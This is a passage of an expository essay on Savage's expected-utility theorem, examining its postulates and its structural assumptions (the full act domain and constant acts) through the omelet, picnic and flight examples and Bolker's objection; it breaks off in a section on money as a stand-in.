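# Savage's structural assumptions and whether any agent, human or artificial, can satisfy them

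## What Savage's theorem says and what it assumes

Savage's theorem is a result in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know what its choices will bring about. If an agent's preferences obey seven conditions, called postulates, the agent ranks its options as if it had a probability for every event and a utility for every outcome (a number for how good the outcome is). Given those probabilities and utilities, it prefers whichever option has the higher expected utility, the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities. Decision theorists call a result of this kind a representation theorem. Leonard Savage published the proof in 1954 in *The Foundations of Statistics* (revised edition 1972). According to Abdellaoui and Wakker (2020), in *Savage for dummies and experts*, the theorem counts as the most convincing justification for maximizing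 expected utility with subjective probabilities.

### Probability and utility from preferences alone

An agent's choices depend on what it believes and what it wants, and a single choice is not enough to tell which of the two explains it. Someone who backs the grey horse may think it is fast, or the bookmaker may have offered a better prize on it. The usual solution was to fix one of the two quantities and solve for the other.

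John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, in their 1944 book on the theory of games, took probabilities as given. Their agent chooses among lotteries with known odds, such as a ticket with one chance in ten of winning a car, and they derived a utility for each prize from the agent's preferences among lotteries. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti instead took money as the measure of value and derived probabilities from the prices people would accept for bets. Suppose a ticket pays 100 dollars if a certain candidate wins, and a person would be equally willing to buy or sell it for 25 dollars. That person's probability for the win is then 0.25. The method fails when the sums are so large that each additional dollar matters less to the person than the one before.

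Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, present Savage's work as the union of these two strands. They group the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey with de Finetti, which understates Ramsey's contribution. Gaifman and Liu (2018) recount in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory* that Ramsey distrusted money for this same reason, and that in 1926 he proposed a way to derive both probabilities and utilities from preferences, using an abstract scale of value. Few people noticed his proposal until Savage's book appeared, and Savage built his own system differently.

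### The omelet problem

Savage introduces the plan with an example. A cook finds five good eggs already broken into a bowl and a sixth, unbroken, beside it. The sixth egg may be rotten, and it will be wasted if it doesn't go into the omelet. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away.

| Act | Egg is good | Egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | Six-egg omelet | No omelet, with all five good eggs destroyed |
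| Break into saucer | Six-egg omelet, plus a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelet, plus a saucer to wash |
| Throw away | Five-egg omelet, but a good egg destroyed | Five-egg omelet |

The two columns are states. A state is a complete description of everything relevant that the agent does not control, and exactly one state is true. An event is a set of states. The six different entries in the table are consequences, which are outcomes described so fully that their value to the agent does not depend on the state. An act, in Savage's sense, is a row of the table, a function that assigns a consequence to every state, so two acts with the same row are the same act.

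The last element is the preference relation. The agent weakly prefers one act to another when it likes the first at least as well, and strictly prefers the first when it likes the first better. Savage wants to determine preferences from choices rather than introspection. Roughly, to prefer one act to another is to choose it when they are the only two options. He concedes that this test alone cannot distinguish preference from indifference, and suggests adding a tiny bonus to one of the acts to see whether the agent then chooses that act.

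The table may look too small for real decisions, but Savage would enlarge it to fit them. If the cook does not know whether one rotten egg would spoil a six-egg omelet, the table needs four states, because the egg may be good or rotten and one rotten egg may or may not be enough to spoil the omelet. If the cook must consider what to eat if the omelet fails, the table needs more rows, for acts such as "break into bowl, and in case of disaster have toast". A whole plan counts as one act, so the agent in the theory decides once and for all.

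The theorem has to deliver utilities and probabilities like the following invented ones. Let the six-egg omelet have utility 1, the same with a saucer to wash 0.95, the five-egg omelet 0.8, that with a saucer to wash 0.75, the five-egg omelet with a good egg destroyed 0.7, and no omelet 0. If the cook thinks the egg is good with probability 0.9, breaking it into the bowl has an expected utility of 0.9, breaking it into the saucer 0.93 (that is, 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.75), and throwing it away 0.71, so the cook should use the saucer.

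The theorem goes in the opposite direction, from the ranking to the numbers, and three acts are far too few for that. With these utilities, the saucer is best for every probability between 1/6 and 15/16, so we can infer very little about the probability from the cook's choice, and many other utilities would fit that choice too. Gaifman and Liu observe that a ranking over finitely many events usually constrains the numbers without fixing them. Savage gets unique numbers by having the agent rank vastly more acts than the cook's three.

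### The seven postulates

The postulates use three more notions. A constant act yields the same consequence in every state. The agent prefers one consequence to another when it prefers the constant act that yields the first to the constant act that yields the second. It prefers one act to another *given* an event if it would prefer the first after both were changed to agree with each other in every state outside that event. An event is null if the agent is indifferent among all acts given that event.

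- P1, ordering. Of any two acts the agent weakly prefers at least one to the other, and its preferences are transitive. Someone who would rather swim than shower, and rather shower than have a beer, would rather swim than have a beer.
- P2, the sure-thing principle. Where two acts have the same consequences, those shared consequences do not affect which act the agent prefers. If two bets differ only when horse A or horse B wins, it does not matter whether both pay nothing or both pay 100 dollars when horse C wins.
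- P3, stable tastes. The agent's preference between two consequences is the same given any event that is not null. Whoever prefers 100 dollars to nothing does so given that horse A wins, and also given that horse B wins.
- P4, stable beliefs. Which of two events the agent would rather bet on does not depend on the prize. Someone who would rather win a dollar if the brown egg is good than if the white egg is good feels the same way about a penny.
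- P5, non-triviality. The agent strictly prefers some consequence to some other. The cook would rather have an omelet than none.
- P6, small events. Suppose the agent strictly prefers one act to another, and take any consequence, however good or bad. The agent can divide the states into finitely many events, so small that putting this consequence into either act on any one of them leaves the preference standing. A preference for one bet over another survives if the better bet would also ruin the bettor should a coin fall heads on every one of a great many tosses.
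- P7, dominance by consequences. If the agent weakly prefers an act to each consequence that a second act could yield, it weakly prefers the first act to the second; the same holds with the preferences reversed, and given any event. Someone who likes a lottery ticket at least as well as each prize in a rival draw likes it at least as well as a place in that draw.

Savage introduces P2 with the example of a businessman who would buy a property if he knew that the Republican would win the next election, and would also buy it if he knew that the Democrat would, so he buys it without knowing who will win. Pawitan and Lee object that the example fits P2 badly because the businessman compares two acts, while P2 relates four. They are right, but Savage uses the example only to illustrate a loose principle that suggests a formal postulate.

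P3 depends heavily on how one describes the consequences. Savage imagines a picnicker who can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racket. Which is better to own depends on whether there is water nearby, so owning one of them cannot count as a consequence, whereas a refreshing swim with friends can. P7 matters only for acts with infinitely many possible consequences, but it makes P3 redundant, a result that Pawitan and Lee credit to Lorenz Hartmann (2020).

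### The theorem

An agent whose preferences satisfy P1 to P7 has exactly one probability *P* over events, and a utility *U* over consequences, such that for any acts *f* and *g* it weakly prefers *f* to *g* if and only if

∫ *U*(*f*(*s*)) d*P*(*s*) ≥ ∫ *U*(*g*(*s*)) d*P*(*s*).

Here *f*(*s*) is the consequence of *f* in state *s*. For an act with finitely many consequences *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ, the integral is the sum *P*(*E*₁)*U*(*x*₁) + … + *P*(*E*ₙ)*U*(*x*ₙ), where *E*ᵢ is the event in which the act yields *x*ᵢ.

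The probability in Savage's theorem is finitely additive, meaning that the probability of a union of finitely many disjoint events is the sum of their probabilities. The theorem does not establish the same for infinite sequences of disjoint events. Most mathematicians assume this stronger property, called countable additivity, but Savage knew of no argument that an agent who violates it is unreasonable. He pointed out that many people find a uniform probability over all the whole numbers natural. Such a probability violates countable additivity because it assigns zero to each number and one to all of them together.

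The utility function is unique up to scale and zero point. If *U* represents the preferences, the functions that also represent them are exactly those of the form *aU* + *b*, where *a* is positive and *b* is any number. Utility is also bounded, meaning that the utilities of all consequences lie between two fixed numbers. In 1954 Savage thought a bound plausible but did not assume one, because statisticians often find unbounded penalties convenient. He and Peter Fishburn later discovered, to his surprise, that the postulates already imply one.

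The theorem says that the agent ranks acts *as if* it had these probabilities and utilities. Its preferences might be quite disconnected from what it actually believes and desires, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* point out, and another formula might describe the same preferences and match the agent's psychology better. The *Notes* nonetheless favour treating the probabilities and utilities as the agent's real beliefs and desires, because this best explains why the preferences have the structure they do.

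### How the proof gets from preferences to numbers

The proof first derives an ordering of events from the agent's preferences. Take two consequences, one better than the other; P5 guarantees that such a pair exists. A bet on an event yields the better consequence if the event obtains and the worse one if it does not. Savage counts event *B* as at least as likely as event *A* if the agent weakly prefers the bet on *B*, and by P4 it does not matter which such pair is used. Now suppose that *D* overlaps with neither *A* nor *B*. The bets on *A* and on *B* both lose if *D* obtains. The bets on "*A* or *D*" and on "*B* or *D*" both win if *D* obtains, and are otherwise the same as the first two. P2 therefore requires the agent to rank the second pair as it ranks the first, so adding *D* to both events does not change their order. An ordering with this property, in which the impossible event is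 no more likely than any other and strictly less likely than the certain one, is a qualitative probability.

The ordering has no numbers yet, and it may not match any numerical probability. Gaifman and Liu cite a five-state example, published by Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg in 1959, in which none does. P6 rules out such cases because it lets the agent divide the set of all states into any number *n* of almost equally likely pieces. Savage measures an event by the largest number *k* such that some *k* of the pieces together are no likelier than the event. If *n* is 1,000 and *k* is 250, his inequalities place the probability between 0.249 and 0.252. As *n* grows, the interval shrinks to a point, so only one probability matches the ordering. The proof also shows that every event can be divided in any ratio, so an event of probability 0.6 contains events of every probability from 0 to 0.6.

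Savage derives utilities last. He proves that the agent is indifferent between any two acts that yield the same finite list of consequences with the same probabilities. For example, a one-in-five chance of a car is worth the same to the agent whether it depends on the weather or on a horse race. Since events can be divided in any ratio, there is an act for every finite list of consequences and probabilities. Acts can therefore be treated as lotteries, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's method applies, with the agent's own probabilities in place of known odds. Suppose "no omelet" has utility 0 and the six-egg omelet has utility 1. The utility of the five-egg omelet is then the unique probability *p*, between 0 and 1, at which the cook is indifferent between having it for certain and taking a gamble that gives the six-egg omelet with probability *p* and no omelet otherwise. P7 extends the result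 to acts with infinitely many consequences.

### Rationality axioms and structural assumptions

The proof has two kinds of premises. Rationality axioms, of which transitivity is the standard example, constrain how a rational agent's preferences fit together. Savage reports that when he notices himself preferring *f* to *g*, *g* to *h* and *h* to *f*, he feels the discomfort of having contradicted himself and finds it easy to give up one of the three preferences. Structural assumptions specify which states, consequences and acts exist for the agent to rank. An agent whose world has too few states to satisfy such an assumption is not irrational for that reason. In *Subjective Expected Utility*, a review of such theories, Fishburn writes of "structural axioms that facilitate mathematical derivations".

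Abdellaoui and Wakker classify the postulates without relying on intuitions about rationality, by asking whether maximizing expected utility entails each one. Any agent that maximizes expected utility and is not indifferent among all consequences satisfies P1 to P5, but it can violate P6. Suppose such an agent is uncertain only about the roll of a fair die. It prefers a bet on "one or two" to a bet on "one". If the second bet also wins on "three", the preference disappears, and the agent has no event smaller than a single face. It therefore violates P6, though nothing is wrong with its preferences. This test does not perfectly match the distinction between rationality and structural axioms, since it groups P5 with the rationality axioms although P5 requires only that the agent not be indifferent among all consequences. Abdellaoui and Wakker set P7 aside, but it belongs in spirit with the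 sure-thing principle, as Savage himself says.

P6 is therefore the one structural assumption among the seven postulates. It is phrased as a condition on preferences, but it requires an infinitely divisible state space, so no agent with finitely many states can satisfy it together with the other six.

The full act domain assumption, which the *Notes to Decision Theory* call the Rectangular Field Assumption, is that every function from states to consequences counts as an act and has a place in the ranking. In the omelet problem, two states and six consequences make 36 functions, of which the cook can perform three. None of the postulates includes this assumption. The end papers of Savage's book, which collect the postulates for reference, describe acts as "arbitrary functions" from states to consequences in a list of the theory's subject matter, just before P1. P1 then requires the agent to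 rank every pair of acts, so the agent must rank all 36. Gaifman and Liu remark that Savage also assumes, without saying so, that taking one act's consequences in the states where an event occurs and another's in the remaining states always produces a third act. The phrase in the end papers does imply this, but it is a description of the framework, and Savage does not defend it as he defends each postulate.

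The remaining assumption is that there is a constant act for every consequence. This follows from the full act domain, since a constant function is a function, but the proof also relies on it separately. P3 and P7 use constant acts to compare consequences, and so does the step that finds the utility of a five-egg omelet by offering it for certain. None of the cook's three acts is constant. Gaifman and Liu note that Savage never states this assumption either. He introduces constant acts as "of special interest", uses them to define preference among consequences, and then assumes that one exists for every consequence he needs.

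## Acts as arbitrary pairings of states with consequences

Because the act domain is full, Savage's agent must rank every function from states to consequences, including the 33 in the omelet problem that the cook cannot perform. With *n* states and *k* consequences there are *k*ⁿ such functions (here 6² = 36), because each state can be paired with any of the *k* consequences, whatever the other states are paired with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* credits the philosopher John Broome with the name "rectangular field assumption". In the omelet problem, the rectangle is a grid with the six consequences listed along the top for a good egg and down the side for a rotten one. Each of the 36 squares is an act the agent must rank.

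The number of acts rises quickly as the states become more detailed. The four-state version of the problem, in which one rotten egg may or may not spoil the omelet, has at least 6⁴ = 1,296 acts, and the cook can still perform only three. Fishburn describes a construction that starts from the acts the agent really has, but it makes the number here much larger. In this construction, a state is a function that assigns a consequence to each available act. If each of the cook's three acts can turn out in either of the two ways that Savage lists for it, there are 2³ = 8 states and 6⁸ = 1,679,616 functions from those states to the six consequences.

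### What the other 33 acts would require

Three of the acts that the cook cannot perform are as follows (the names are invented).

| Act | Egg is good | Egg is rotten | What it would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free wash | Six-egg omelet | Five-egg omelet, plus a saucer to wash | The cook uses the saucer, and someone else washes it if the egg is good |
| Foresight | Six-egg omelet | Five-egg omelet | The cook can tell whether the egg is rotten without breaking it |
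| Reversed bowl | No omelet, with all five good eggs destroyed | Six-egg omelet | A good egg ruins the other five, and a rotten egg completes a six-egg omelet |

A helpful guest could make "free wash" available this evening. "Foresight" needs information that the cook lacks, but its expected utility is easy to calculate. With the earlier utilities and a probability of 0.9 that the egg is good, it is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.98, against 0.93 for the saucer, so a way of testing the egg would be worth up to 0.05 in utility. People make comparisons like this whenever they decide whether to pay for information.

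"Reversed bowl" is a much stranger act. Gaifman and Liu (2015) point out in *Context-Dependent Utilities* that a six-egg omelet here means one made from the story's six eggs, with the sixth egg good. No guest or instrument can produce one when the sixth egg is rotten.

The two columns of Savage's table have no entry in common. Fishburn notes that in realistic problems the consequences that could occur in one state may easily be entirely different from those that could occur in another. Of the 36 acts, 3 × 3 = 9 give each state a consequence from its own column, including the cook's three acts as well as "free wash" and "foresight". The other 27 give at least one state a consequence that none of the cook's acts could produce there.

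### Cut-and-paste

The operation that generates those nine acts from the cook's three is what Gaifman and Liu call "cut-and-paste". Given two acts *f* and *g* and an event *E*, it produces the act *h* with

*h*(*s*) = *f*(*s*) if *s* is in *E*, and *h*(*s*) = *g*(*s*) if *s* is not in *E*.

A set of acts is closed under cut-and-paste if, for any acts *f* and *g* in the set and any event, it also contains the act that matches *f* on that event and *g* elsewhere. "Foresight", for example, has the consequence of breaking the egg into the bowl if the egg is good, and the consequence of throwing it away if the egg is rotten. Cutting and pasting never moves a consequence to a different state, so the cook's three acts generate only nine acts in total. Closure under cut-and-paste is therefore a weaker assumption than the full act domain. In a problem with finitely many states, however, closure gives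 the full act domain if the set also contains a constant act for every consequence, because pasting constant acts together produces every function from states to consequences.

The proof cannot do without pasted acts. The sure-thing principle, P2, applies to acts that share consequences in some states, and no two of the cook's acts have the same consequence in either state. P2 therefore puts no constraint at all on how the cook ranks the three available acts. It begins to matter when the ranking includes acts like the first and last of these:

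| Act | Egg is good | Egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Free wash | Six-egg omelet | Five-egg omelet, plus a saucer to wash |
| Break into saucer | Six-egg omelet, plus a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelet, plus a saucer to wash |
| Break into bowl | Six-egg omelet | No omelet, with all five good eggs destroyed |
| Blind saucer | Six-egg omelet, plus a saucer to wash | No omelet, with all five good eggs destroyed |

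"Blind saucer" has roughly the consequences of breaking the egg into a saucer and tipping it into the bowl without looking. By P2, a cook who prefers "free wash" to breaking the egg into the saucer must also prefer breaking it into the bowl to "blind saucer", because the acts in each pair differ only in whether there is a saucer to wash if the egg is good. In Savage's theory, having these preferences is what it means to prefer the bowl to the saucer *given* that the egg is good. Most cooks surely have that preference, but each comparison that defines it involves an act they cannot perform.

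The likelihood ordering requires acts from outside the nine. To find out whether the cook thinks a good egg is more likely than a rotten one, Savage checks whether the cook prefers a bet on "good" to a bet on "rotten" for the same two prizes. If the prizes are the six-egg omelet and no omelet, the bet on "good" is the act of breaking the egg into the bowl, and the bet on "rotten" is "reversed bowl", which is not among the nine. The same problem arises with any two consequences from the table. Each of the six belongs to only one column, so at least one of the two bets puts a consequence in a state where it cannot occur. Savage's method requires such a pair of bets for every two events, however complicated.

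### How much of the domain the proof needs

Savage's theory does not need the full act domain. Fishburn describes Savage's set of acts as all functions from states to consequences "or some large subset" of them. Gaifman and Liu observe that Savage sometimes assumes a ranking of every function even when there are as many states, and as many consequences, as there are real numbers. The acts then outnumber the real numbers, which they call "exorbitant". They derive expected utility from P1 to P6 alone using only simple acts, which have finitely many possible consequences, each occurring on an event. Their derivation needs just two constant acts.

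This answers the complaint that there are too many acts, but only partly answers the complaint that some are impossible. If the two constant acts yield prizes that could be awarded in any state, the smaller domain need not contain "reversed bowl", but it does contain "foresight". The proof still uses acts that match one act if an event occurs and another if it does not, and an agent can rarely make its conduct depend on an event it has not yet observed.

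### Bolker's objection

The objection to Savage's impossible acts is often named after the mathematician Ethan Bolker. *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (Bolker, 1967) compares the classical theories with one by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, whose agents rank propositions instead of acts. In Bolker's version of the objection, it is unreasonable to ask decision makers for preferences about events or lotteries they feel cannot occur. He added that people could just as well have named the objection after Jeffrey.

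1. Some functions from states to consequences contradict the causal relations that the agent believes in. For example, one function assigns war to every state in which it rains tomorrow and peace to every other state.
2. A rational agent need not rank options that it takes to be impossible.
3. Savage's theorem applies only to agents that rank all of these functions.
4. Therefore an agent can be rational without satisfying the conditions of the theorem, and the theorem does not show that rational agents maximize expected utility.

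The conclusion is modest. It leaves open that rational agents do maximize expected utility, for some reason other than Savage's.

It is hard to deny that the domain contains functions of this kind. Broome (1990) explains in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* that setting up a gamble alters the causal relations in the world. A gamble might attach fine weather tomorrow to a coin's landing heads, although a coin toss cannot determine the weather. To rank this gamble, a person has to imagine being offered it. According to Broome, Jeffrey thought the main advantage of his own theory was that it lets people keep their actual beliefs about causes.

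Describing consequences in less detail might avoid the conflict, since "peace" can occur in any weather, but Savage's other postulates need the detail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone choosing between cocoa and lemonade for the weekend, who likes lemonade better on hot days than on cold ones. P3 requires that the value of a consequence not depend on the state, so the consequence must be "I drink lemonade in hot weather" rather than "I drink lemonade". The full act domain then includes an act that yields "I drink lemonade in hot weather" when the weather is cold. This act is not just causally impossible but self-contradictory. The more detail one adds to the consequences to make P3 plausible, the more of these acts there are.

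P2 creates the same pressure, as a problem by the economist Maurice Allais shows. In the encyclopedia's version, someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets. People choose between a certain 2,400 dollars and a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, 2,500 dollars on tickets 2 to 34, and 2,400 dollars on the rest. Many take the certain amount. When tickets 35 to 100 instead pay nothing under either option, many of the same people switch to the gamble. This violates P2, because only a shared consequence has changed.

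One way to defend these people is to say that winning nothing after turning down a sure 2,400 dollars feels worse than just winning nothing, so it is a different consequence. Their preferences then no longer conflict with P2. But the full act domain now includes an act that yields "nothing, after turning down a sure 2,400 dollars" on ticket 1 and "nothing, with no sure prize on offer" on all the other tickets. Under this act, a ticket drawn after the choice would have to determine whether a sure prize had been on offer.

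The premise that a rational agent need not rank impossible options is more controversial. Fishburn reports that the difficulty did not greatly bother Savage, who found the comparisons conceptually reasonable, and the encyclopedia cites James Dreier (1996) for the view that it is not very important. The cook can easily rank "Foresight", which gives their view some support. But the cook can imagine being able to test the egg while keeping every belief about what rotten eggs do to omelets. To rank "war if it rains, peace if not", an agent must imagine a world in which rain causes war. Some agents may have a preference about this, though it is unclear what such a preference would amount to. The objection requires only that an agent without one is not irrational for lacking it.

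That claim is plausible. Only the completeness half of P1 requires an agent to have a preference about any particular pair of acts. Transitivity and the sure-thing principle constrain how its preferences fit together. The natural argument for completeness is that an agent facing two options must take one of them, and this argument doesn't apply to options the agent is certain it will never face.

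### Extending real preferences to hypothetical acts

One reply is that agents may have no preferences about impossible acts, but that this doesn't matter. Molnar (2017), in *A Savage-Like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility*, calls the full domain "not a restrictive assumption", because we can add options to an agent's ranking without changing its original preferences. On this view, a theorist can fill in the 33 missing places for the cook. Savage's theorem then applies to the completed ranking, which includes the cook's real preferences.

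Molnar's reply requires an extension that satisfies all of Savage's postulates, and sometimes none exists. Molnar is right if the ranking only has to be complete and transitive, since one could keep the cook's three acts in their order and put the other 33 below them, all tied. But the cook would then be indifferent among all the consequences, which violates P5.

Sometimes hypothetical acts cannot be added in a way that satisfies Savage's postulates without changing the agent's original preferences. This happens in the five-state example by Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg, in which no numerical probability matches the agent's ordering of events. With two prizes, five states allow 2⁵ = 32 bets, and the agent can rank them all in accordance with P1 to P5. Suppose we add hypothetical bets that also depend on coin tosses, as many as P6 requires. If the larger ranking satisfied all seven postulates,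 Savage's theorem would supply a probability that matched it, and this probability would also match the ranking of the original 32 bets. No such probability exists, so no extension of the original ranking can satisfy all seven postulates.

The cook has the opposite problem, which is that there are too many extensions. Suppose the cook prefers the saucer to the bowl and the bowl to throwing the egg away. One extension comes from the earlier utilities and a probability of 0.9 that the egg is good; call this the confident cook. Another comes from a probability of only 0.2 and a different set of utilities: 1 for the six-egg omelet, 0.98 for the same with a saucer to wash, 0.1 for the five-egg omelet, 0.08 for that with a saucer to wash, 0.05 for the five-egg omelet with a good egg destroyed, and 0 for no omelet. Call this the hopeful cook, who expects the egg to be rotten but cares enormously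 about having six eggs instead of five. Both cooks rank the six consequences in the same order, and both can satisfy P6 if we add coin tosses to the states. Their expected utilities are:

| Act | Confident cook | Hopeful cook |
|---|---|---|
| Break into saucer | 0.93 | 0.26 |
| Break into bowl | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Throw away | 0.71 | 0.09 |
| Reversed bowl | 0.10 | 0.80 |

The two cooks agree about every act they can perform but disagree about whether "reversed bowl" is better than breaking the egg into the bowl. That comparison determines which event each cook considers more likely, and the theorist made it up when filling in the ranking. Savage's theorem assigns exactly one probability to each completed ranking, but the cook's real preferences do not determine which completed ranking is right.

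In his review of a theory that Patrick Suppes published in 1956, Fishburn describes an extreme case in which an agent can satisfy the axioms while ranking only constant acts. Every probability then fits the agent's preferences, because a constant act has the same consequence whichever event occurs.

A weaker result still holds. If an agent's real preferences can be extended to satisfy the postulates, then it chooses among its available acts as if it maximized expected utility for some probability and utility function. How much this restricts its choices depends on how many of the available acts share consequences. The cook's three acts share none, so every ranking of them fits some probability and utility function, and the result rules out no ranking.

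An extension is easier to defend when it does not change the agent's existing beliefs. The decision theorist James Joyce argues that all the structural assumptions in Bolker's theorem for Jeffrey's theory can reasonably be read as extendibility conditions, and he says the theorem has almost none of the defects of Savage's. An extendibility condition requires only that the agent's preferences could be extended to a richer set of options, not that the agent has already ranked them. A cook who has never thought about the next toss of a coin can form an opinion about it and keep every opinion about eggs. But the same cook would have to suppose that a rotten egg can complete a good omelet in order to fit "reversed bowl" into their preferences.

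## Constant acts

Six of the 36 functions in the omelet problem are constant acts, one for each consequence. Each has the same consequence whether the egg is good or rotten. The cook can perform none of them, because no consequence in Savage's table can occur in both states. Savage depends on them more than on the other impossible acts, because he uses them to define what it means to prefer one consequence to another.

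Gaifman and Liu's constant-acts assumption is that for every consequence *a* there is an act *c*ₐ such that *c*ₐ(*s*) = *a* in every state *s*. With *k* consequences, this adds only *k* acts to the agent's ranking, however many states there are.

### Where Savage relies on the assumption

The agent ranks consequences by ranking their constant acts, so a consequence without a constant act is unranked, and P3 does not constrain it. P5 guarantees only that two constant acts exist, since it requires only that the agent prefer one consequence to another.

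Savage makes the assumption at the beginning of his chapter on utility. He groups all the acts that yield the same finite list of consequences with the same probabilities, and calls the group a gamble. He then asserts that every gamble contains at least one act, citing his earlier result that events can be divided in any ratio. That result supplies events with the right probabilities, but it does not show that any act assigns the listed consequences to those events. When the list has only one consequence, with probability 1, Savage is asserting that the consequence has a constant act, or one that is constant except on a null event.

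This is easy to miss because, as Gaifman and Liu point out, Savage hardly mentions "acts that are constant" after introducing them, and the reader has to recognise them from a notation he uses inconsistently.

### Two for probability, one per consequence for utility

Savage needs only two constant acts, one preferred to the other, to derive the agent's probability, because bets with a single pair of prizes are enough to order all events. With only two prizes, P4 adds no constraint, since there is no other pair to compare. Fishburn confirms that Savage's set of consequences can have as few as two members.

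Savage's derivation of utility needs many more constant acts, because it compares getting each consequence for certain with a gamble between two reference prizes. If the consequence is better or worse than both prizes, he uses a wider range that includes all three, but the agent must still rank getting the consequence for certain. The utility of a six-egg omelet therefore depends on how much the cook would like an act that yields one whether the sixth egg is good or rotten.

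P7 can require infinitely many constant acts, since it compares an act with each possible consequence of another.

### An omelet, a swim and a flight

Gaifman and Liu grant that the cook can imagine a miracle in which five good eggs and a rotten one produce a good six-egg omelet. But Savage's theory also requires the cook to take the miracle seriously enough to rank it alongside the real options. They distinguish this requirement from Savage's explicit idealization that the agent has unlimited powers of deduction and knows the answer to every decidable mathematical question. More time and computing power would bring real agents closer to that ideal, but it is hard to see how either would help a cook decide how good it would be to have an omelet that the description of the eggs rules out.

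Savage describes a picnicker who must choose between buying a bathing suit and a tennis racket. The possible consequences include "a refreshing swim with friends" and "sitting on a shadeless beach twiddling a brand-new tennis racket" while the friends swim. A constant act that yields the swim is impossible because it would have to yield the swim even at a picnic with no water. Gaifman and Liu slightly misplace the difficulty when they object that a constant act requires us to suppose that the picnicker sits on the beach with the racket and somehow also enjoys the swim. If the picnic is near water, the picnicker could have had the swim by buying the bathing suit.

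Their own example is a traveller who can reach a nearby city by plane or by train, chooses the plane, and learns at the airport that the airline has cancelled the flight. If the flight runs, the consequence is something like "arrived by plane at two o'clock". The constant-acts assumption requires an act with this consequence in both states, but nobody can arrive on a flight that does not run. A traveller who takes the train arrives by train whether or not the flight runs, so "arrive by train" has a constant act that the traveller can perform, as does "stay at home".

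Fishburn's point that different states may allow entirely different consequences goes back to his 1970 book, which uses *W*(*s*) for the set of consequences that can occur in state *s*. A consequence has a constant act that someone could perform, or at least arrange, only if it belongs to *W*(*s*) for every *s*. The three examples look like this, with some entries invented to complete them.

| Problem | Possible in one state | Possible in the other | Possible in both |
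|---|---|---|---|
| Omelet | Good egg: six-egg omelet; the same with a saucer to wash; five-egg omelet with a good egg destroyed | Rotten egg: no omelet; five-egg omelet; the same with a saucer to wash | Nothing |
| Picnic | Near water: a swim with friends; sitting on the beach with a racket | Near a tennis court: a game with friends; watching them play, with a bathing suit | Nothing |
| Flight | Flight runs: arrive by plane; arrive by train; stay at home | Flight cancelled: stranded at the airport; arrive by train; stay at home | Arrive by train; stay at home |

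According to Gaifman and Liu, Fishburn knew of no axiom system at the time that did without the assumption that *W*(*s*) is the same in every state, and he left the matter as an open problem. His 1981 review lists several theories that "substantially alleviate" the problem. In one, published by Luce and Krantz in 1971, an act can be a function on only some of the states, the ones that matter if the agent chooses it. The review also gives an even simpler example of an impossible pairing, with rain as the state and carrying an umbrella on a bright, sunny day as the consequence.

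### Coarse or fine consequences

The consequences in these examples are quite detailed, but they could be described in less detail. The picnicker can own a tennis racket or a bathing suit anywhere, so if the consequences are just "a tennis racket" and "a bathing suit", both have constant acts, which the picnicker can perform by buying the items at a shop.

The picnicker now violates P3, preferring the bathing suit given that the picnic is near water and the racket given that it is near a tennis court. Savage cannot solve this problem by giving up P3, because Hartmann showed in *Savage's P3 is Redundant* (2020) that it follows from the other postulates. Frahm and Hartmann (2023), in *Erratum to "Savage's P3 is Redundant"*, add that the proof does not need P5 or P6, so an agent that violates P3 must also violate P1, P2, P4 or P7.

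The picnicker's preferences violate P7. Suppose the picnic is near water with probability 0.6 and near a court with probability 0.4. A bathing suit is worth 1 near water and 0 near a court, and a racket is worth 0 near water and 0.8 near a court. Owning the suit then has an expected value of 0.6, and owning the racket 0.32. Suppose also that an act yields the suit if the picnic is near water and the racket if it is near a court. The picnicker likes the suit at least as well as either item, so P7 requires the picnicker to like the suit at least as well as the act. But the act has an expected value of 0.6 + 0.32 = 0.92, so the picnicker would prefer it to the suit.

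Savage avoids this by describing consequences more finely. He thinks that if one carries the analysis "to its limit", no event can reverse a preference between consequences. But a swim needs water, and "I drink lemonade in hot weather" needs heat. A constant act would have to produce the same consequence in every state, including those without water or heat, so the constant acts for these consequences are impossible.

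*A parsimonious theory of evidence-based choice* (2016) describes models, including one that Skiadas published in 1997, in which a consequence is just the pair of an act and a state. Each consequence therefore occurs in only one state, so its value cannot change from one state to another, and no constant act can produce it if there are two or more states.

Savage's theory requires every consequence to be possible in every state and to have the same value in each. A coarsely described consequence can occur in every state, but its value changes from one to another. Adding enough detail to fix the value makes the consequence impossible in some states. Some descriptions do meet both requirements, as "arrive by train" does if the traveller's day in the city does not depend on whether the flight runs. But if a storm may have grounded the plane, arriving by train could mean arriving for a meeting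 that nobody else can reach. The traveller would then have to include the meeting in the description, and no constant act could produce that consequence because it could not occur in every state.

Savage knew that real decisions fall short of his ideal. In his example, a man called Jones can spend a thousand dollars on a sedan or a convertible, or keep the money. People usually treat these as three sure enjoyments. But the convertible is fragile and is worth having only if Jones gets his long holiday somewhere warm and scenic. If someone in his family falls ill, he may need the money, and if prices are about to soar, he would be better off with either car. Savage concludes that a consequence is "an idealization that can perhaps never be well approximated", and that in practice we must treat acts with uncertain consequences as if they were sure consequences. *A parsimonious theory of evidence-based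 choice* reports that he later remarked, in an exchange with the economist Robert Aumann published in 1990, that this discussion reflected his awareness of the difficulties with consequences whose utility is independent of the state.

Coarse consequences are harmless when the states don't affect their value. Savage mentions a lottery in which someone draws numbered tickets from a drum. A car is worth the same to Jones whichever number is drawn, so "a car" can be a consequence that includes all its uncertainties about holidays and illness. Eggs, picnic sites and cancelled flights, however, are in the decision problem because they affect how good the outcomes are.

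### Money as a stand-in

The constant-acts assumption might hold in a weaker form. Gaifman and Liu themselves say that it requires the traveller's arrival by plane, "or something with the same utility-value", to be available when the flight does not run. Perhaps the cook can imagine some other, equally good benefit instead of a miraculous omelet.

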